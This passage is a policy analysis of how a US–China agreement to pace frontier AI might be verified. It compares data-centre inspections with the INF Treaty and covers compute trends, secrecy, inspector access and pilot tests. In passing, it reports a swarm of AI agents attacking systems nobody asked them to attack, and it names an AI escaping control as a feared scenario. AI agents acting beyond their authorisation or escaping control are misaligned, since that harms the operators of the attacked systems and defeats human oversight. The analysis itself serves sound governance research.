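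Technical progress would also weaken any fixed limit. START's ceilings stayed the same for 15 years, but the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Because chips are becoming more efficient, Epoch expects the Omaha site to have 2.7 times as much computing power per megawatt by the third quarter of 2028. An analyst who saw the same amount of cooling equipment would then have to raise the upper estimate of the site's computing power by the same factor.

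Better training methods have a similar effect, because they reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. If that number halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and the example site could train it in six days instead of two months. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to monitor more and smaller sites, which are the hardest to detect by satellite. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They think governments could instead use verification to monitor the most advanced models, which would give them time to prepare defences before many others can afford to develop the same abilities.

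## Whether states running classified AI projects would accept inspectors

In February 1986 the Soviet bloc was still proposing inspections that a host could refuse, but in December 1987 Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. A position that had looked fixed for four decades changed in less than two years. So if Beijing or Washington would turn inspectors away from its AI projects today, that is weak evidence of what either would do in 2028. Nor would it suggest that a change is coming, since no one could have told from the Soviet refusals of 1984 that they were about to end.

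By 1987, several conditions favored inspections. Both governments wanted to get rid of the missiles, and the secrets at the bases had lost some of their value. Inspectors had a narrow task, and each side could tolerate the same visits at home. Gorbachev could overrule his generals. The two countries had also tried milder forms of access, at army exercises and near test sites, before opening missile bases.

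### Who wants to slow down

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,224 signatures by the time the blogger thezvi quoted this central request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same worry among the industry's leaders, and Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wanted a deal like those on nuclear weapons.

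In September, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for going more slowly because AI systems were increasingly building their own successors and a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He suggested that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and their companies agree on common limits, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible".

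Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic likewise argued that democracies must lead and that they already have a substantial lead in computing power.

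The INF Treaty left both sides with no missiles of the banned class. A slowdown that keeps the United States ahead offers Beijing much less. Karpf (2026) raised a related objection in the United States in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that an industry should not police itself and that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Chinese officials could make the same objections about the United States.

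The American government has moved cautiously. Amodei welcomed steps the White House took in September, during a Chinese state visit, to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He also noted that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended measures similar to his outside evaluators. A hotline doesn't restrict AI projects or give inspectors access to them, but it could become more useful. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were also only communications offices, but the superpowers soon used them to announce inspections.

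The United States is trying to keep advanced AI from its rivals. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Amodei wants the United States to maintain those controls while it talks to China.

China's government set out its general position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It said all countries have equal rights to develop AI, supported talks at the United Nations about an international governing body, and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress. It did not offer inspections. Export controls make such an offer less likely, because a government has little reason to open its data centres to a rival that is trying to deny it the chips to fill them.

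Moscow accepted inspectors in the 1980s largely to remove the Pershing II, and that pressure worked because the Americans were willing to give the missile up. Export controls could work the same way only if Washington were prepared to relax them in return for access, which Amodei does not propose.

### A warning instead of a limit

Daley, who wrote about the test-ban talks of 1963, suggests a more modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations on certain kinds of chip. Such a run would be legal only if its owner had declared it and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records under their own national laws. A technical body run jointly by the two governments would compare the records with lists of chips, and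 could ask for access if something looked wrong.

Neither country would have to stop anything, so they would not need to agree on who should be ahead. Each would gain protection against surprise. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if both expect AI development to continue and neither is confident that a short lead would become permanent. He concedes that the country in front would have no reason to join if a lead might be decisive.

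That possibility is the most serious objection to any agreement on AI, and the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model shows why. There, a state gained 60 by cheating undetected and lost 40 if its rival caught it, so a 60 per cent chance of detection was enough to remove the temptation. The required chance rises quickly as the gain from undetected cheating grows.

| Gain from undetected cheating | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter |
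|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 600 | 40 | 94% |
| 6,000 | 40 | 99.3% |

No inspection system in the Cold War came close to the last row. Even those figures are optimistic, because they depend on the rival still being able to punish a state it catches cheating. The rival may not be able to do so if the cheating state already has a decisive lead.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026) draw on their experience in nuclear policy to warn against planning for the worst case. They accept that this is hard to avoid, because the greater the possible consequences of a technology, the harder it is for a government to dismiss the most frightening scenario. For AI, those scenarios are a system that escapes control and an adversary that crosses an important threshold first. Their advice is sound for designing inspections. Maynard Glitman's team could always imagine one more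 way for the Soviets to cheat, and would never have finished a treaty that had to prevent every one of them. The advice is less help to a leader who believes that the next threshold decides everything, because the worst case is that leader's reason both for wanting an agreement and for distrusting it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers some evidence against the idea of a decisive lead. It models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries. The closer the follower gets, the less there is to pick up, so a leader that paused would stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. This makes pausing less dangerous for the leader.

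However, Gan also finds that agreements weaken with age. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier, which the pause has frozen. Suppose a project started on the first day of the pause would need twelve months to catch up, and the computing power available to it doubles every year. A project started a year later would need about six months, and one started two years later about three. If the other side took eight months to detect the project, argue about it and respond, the pause would stop being safe after roughly seven months, because a project started later could catch up before the other side responded.

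In Gan's calculations, verified safety research by both sides would keep a pause supportable until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring would keep it supportable until month 31.8. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the Cold War record on responding quickly is poor. Moscow took six years to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty, and the dispute over the 9M729 missile lasted even longer.

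### Secrets that fit in a pocket

American inspectors at Votkinsk learned the length of the SS-25's second stage. They could not have built an SS-25 from that measurement, and the United States had its own long-range missiles. Design secrets mattered to the Soviet armed forces, but the treaty was about the number and type of missiles, so inspectors could do their work without learning how the missiles were designed.

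An AI project's secrets are worth more to a thief. Someone who copied a model file would have the finished product, and a researcher who overheard a better training method could explain it to colleagues the next day. Daley adds that, even without stealing anything, a monitor might learn from records of chip use how quickly a country can gather computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

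Optimists reply that inspectors may not need to go inside, as the Americans at Votkinsk never did. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, proposes equipment for this purpose that engineers could add to existing data centres.

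Hosts could also take ordinary precautions, such as searching inspectors for storage drives, just as American customs officers searched Soviet inspectors' luggage. Ideas are harder to protect. Interviews with staff are one of the few methods governments could use soon, according to Baker and colleagues, but an interviewer who knows enough to detect a lie would also recognise valuable ideas. Monitoring devices would reveal less, but none is yet reliable against a determined cheat. Security agencies would therefore most dislike the checks that are most likely to work in the next few years.

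Trusting the inspection devices would also be difficult. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on an online forum, Washington and Moscow never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, even after decades of talks, because each feared that the other's spies would hide something in it. INF inspectors addressed this fear for neutron detectors by letting the Soviets take one apart. A modern processor has billions of components, though, and no visiting team could examine them all in 30 days.

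### Why better monitoring may not make agreement easier

Daley's central argument is that these problems make each other worse. A host government worried about spying restricts the data it will hand over, which leaves its rival less sure that the host is complying. Better analysis can make up for some of the missing data, but it can also extract more secrets from the data the host does provide. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combined them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records. The host also has to consider what its rival might infer from stored data using AI systems ten years later. So the host restricts access further, while the rival asks for more.

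To slow this down, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. At the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example, which has 50,000 chips, one yes-or-no answer a month would give the rival twelve pieces of information a year, while hourly readings from every chip would give it 438 million.

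Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six limited tasks, but Daley regards this as unproven for a whole system facing a hostile state. He also admits that no agreement can control what a government works out from its own satellites and spies.

The record of missile inspections is somewhat more encouraging than Daley's argument. When Russian inspectors complained that the covers on American warheads might hide something, the Americans loosened the cloth a little, and inspections continued. Small concessions like this usually resolved the complaint, so demands for access did not keep growing. This was partly because an X-ray of a rocket's edges contains limited information, however good the analyst. Daley's warning applies best to records of computing, which may contain far more information than either side realises when they agree to exchange them.

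### Finding something narrow to inspect

An INF inspector looked for missiles of known dimensions, and after the ban any missile of that class was a violation. AI has no equivalent because the same technology has many permitted uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* considers the nuclear comparison flawed for this reason. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, describes traditional arms control as poorly suited to AI systems that match human abilities across the board. It suggests other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses.

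Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe. A silo is large and fixed and has only one use, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, though Daley points out that ordinary politics also helped defeat the attempt to create one. A large data centre is fixed in place like a silo, but like the fermenter and its factory, it can have many uses and may contain commercial secrets.

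The scope of inspections would depend on what governments decide to restrict. Inspectors enforcing a rule on large training runs could concentrate on big clusters of chips, but enforcing a rule against certain kinds of research would be much more intrusive. For that purpose, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers searches of buildings, files and computers under international warrants, perhaps approved by a judge appointed with the host's consent. By comparison, INF inspectors could not open a box smaller than a missile stage. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China letting foreigners search its researchers' files.

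So the narrower rule has a better chance, but it may not last. Daley thinks it is defensible for now to monitor the computing used in training, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of electricity and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He warns that developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, without a new training run to declare.

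Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 treaties and their inspectors for the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish research institute. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, they list the speed of change among the main differences from earlier treaties. The rules for inspecting chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, while AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the parties to the INF treaty amended their detailed inspection agreement 16 times in 13 years of inspections, or about once every ten months. But they never had to renegotiate what the treaty banned, and the parties to an AI agreement probably would.

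Panda and McKeon tell AI researchers to expect tedious work on definitions. Negotiators will have to decide which chips count, and how to add up a training run split among several companies or countries. In May 1988 the INF negotiators worked through a night over the length of a canister, which is easier to measure than a training run.

### Equal access and private companies

Each side's inspectors would have the same rights, and in 1987 that prospect led the Americans to withdraw their own demand to visit suspect sites. The problem would be greater for AI, because private companies do most of the leading American work and the data centres that train their models also serve customers. A company might tolerate some disclosure to its own government but object strongly to showing a Chinese official how it runs its most valuable business.

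Baker's 2023 study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* found that negotiators in earlier talks were also under pressure to protect commercial secrets, limit disruption and keep national industries competitive, as well as to make the checks effective. Martin Marietta nevertheless admitted Soviet inspectors in 1988.

The burden would also be unequal. If the United States has more computing power, it would have more sites to open. The Soviet Union accepted the heavier burden under the INF Treaty because it wanted the American Pershing II missiles removed. An American president would need to show Congress and the AI companies a comparable gain.

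Short visits alone would provide little assurance in return. The INF Treaty allowed at most 20 short-notice inspections a year. If that many were spread at random over 100 data centres, inspectors would have only about a 3 per cent chance of visiting a particular one during a two-month training run. Missiles stayed in service for years, so inspectors had many chances to find them. An AI agreement would need instruments that stay in place, and inspectors would visit mainly to check them and investigate their readings.

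Andersson Sundén and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their treaty data, and prefer a new international organisation to mutual inspection. Rivals inspect each other directly in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases they counted, but treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors nearly half the time. They argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. A host might also be more willing to admit an inspector who does not report to its main rival, although in Iraq a rival's spies joined an international team.

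Pay would be another problem. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while the same researchers estimate that a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would struggle to hire people who could recognise a disguised training run, and even more to stop AI companies from hiring them away.

They also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because governments are reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful ally. But current detectors raise far too many false alarms. If an alarm on any chip could send inspectors to a secret site, a host state would reasonably refuse to install the detectors.

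### Evaluators and inspectors

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and by November the company had begun working with them. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as an example of a suitable evaluator, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors in some banks. This does not mean that AI companies are close to accepting foreign inspectors.

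| | Outside evaluator in a company | Inspector from a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | The company, or its own government | Two governments, by agreement |
| Purpose | Check safety practices, report incidents and help judge whether models are safe | Check that a state is keeping to an agreed limit |
| What the visitor sees | Much of the company's work, including how it trains models | As little as will settle the question |
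| Who learns the results | The company, regulators and often the public | A government that may use them in a war or a race |
| If the visitor leaks a secret | The company can end the access or go to court | The host can expel the inspector, but the rival keeps the secret |

Panda and McKeon make a similar distinction in nuclear policy. The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checks that civilian nuclear programmes inside a country stay civilian, while arms control treaties let states check each other's promises. They think writers on AI often switch between the two without noticing. The work of an evaluator such as METR is closer to the first kind of check.

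A government could require evaluators of a classified project to hold security clearances and keep their findings secret. The evaluators might well make the project safer, but a rival would see none of the evidence and would have to take the government's word for what they found.

Evaluators could still make international inspection easier to introduce. They will learn which records a company can keep at little expense, which tests a developer can fool and how much an outsider needs to see. In Daley's scheme, companies would first keep reliable records under national law, and the joint body would then check a small part of them. A country whose companies had never admitted outsiders would find it much harder to begin with inspectors from the Chinese or American government.

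### Leaders, agencies and the standard of proof

In 1987 Gorbachev overruled his generals, while Reagan gave way to his intelligence agencies. An agreement on classified AI projects would need the leaders on both sides to overrule their intelligence agencies, or to find checks that those agencies could accept.

The US government can overrule companies, as it showed when Anthropic had to withdraw two models. Overruling the intelligence services would be harder, because they would supply the evidence about Chinese compliance and could tell Congress that it was too weak. Outsiders know much less about how Chinese security agencies would respond, or how far Xi would go to override them.

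Officials who dislike an agreement can usually defeat it by asking for more certainty. Daley takes an example from the historian Nancy Gallagher about the debate over a nuclear test ban. A state can muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, but this would have been difficult to do in secret, and nobody was sure how well it would work in different types of rock. Opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go right for a cheating state, while supporters stressed how much could go wrong. Scientific evidence narrowed the range of reasonable answers, but it could not settle how much risk to accept.

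The same could happen with AI, and the burden of proof favours the opponents. One of the main difficulties listed in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is that a state may have to prove it is *not* doing something. Even a thousand clean inspections don't prove that a state hasn't cheated. Daley therefore wants specialists to test possible methods of evasion in advance, with agreed assumptions and published margins of error. If both governments trusted the specialists, an opponent who raised a new doubt would have to support it with evidence.

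States might also be more willing to accept a less ambitious agreement. Other researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that in past treaties, how closely states checked a weapon was only partly linked to how dangerous it was. They conclude that AI rules are most feasible with a larger number of light checks rather than very intrusive ones. Light checks would suit security agencies, but they are least useful when a secret project has a lot to gain from cheating.

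In their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026), Christopher LaRoche, a specialist in nuclear policy, and Panda argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The American debate gives them some support. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were still asking companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing. A government cannot promise a rival that its companies will stay below a limit if it has no way to make them.

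But the two tasks can proceed together. The United States proposed Soviet visits to private plants before it had settled every question about them, and the prospect of a treaty forced its agencies to decide which buildings they could open. Panda himself accepts the nuclear comparison in some areas. He and McKeon consider verification one of them, chiefly because the comparison shows that politics has obstructed agreements more often than technology has.

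### Trials before a treaty

Panda and McKeon advise governments to do the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between experts on verification. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas that diplomats later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast to wait that long, so he suggests short rounds of tests, which could begin unofficially or in each country separately. Perry World House has started looking for smaller steps that Beijing might accept on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that old-style superpower treaties are unlikely to return now that there are three leading nuclear powers.

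Trials helped in the 1980s, but governments did not always wait for them. The Joint Verification Experiment took place after the INF Treaty was signed, and the X-ray machine for Votkinsk was not ready until 20 months after the treaty took effect. The negotiators could accept that delay because inspectors could open canisters in the meantime. For a training run, the equivalent would be to show inspectors the code and the model, which a host would be trying to avoid. An AI agreement therefore depends more than the INF Treaty did on equipment that works from the first day.

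American and Chinese engineers could begin with a test at an ordinary commercial data centre, using a harmless model. The host would declare one training run and hide another among its normal work, and the visitors would try to find it with their own sensors on the power cables. Afterwards, the host's security officers would examine everything the sensors had recorded to see what else a rival could learn from it. The test would give both countries' agencies the same measurements to debate, though it would not catch a government that was really cheating.
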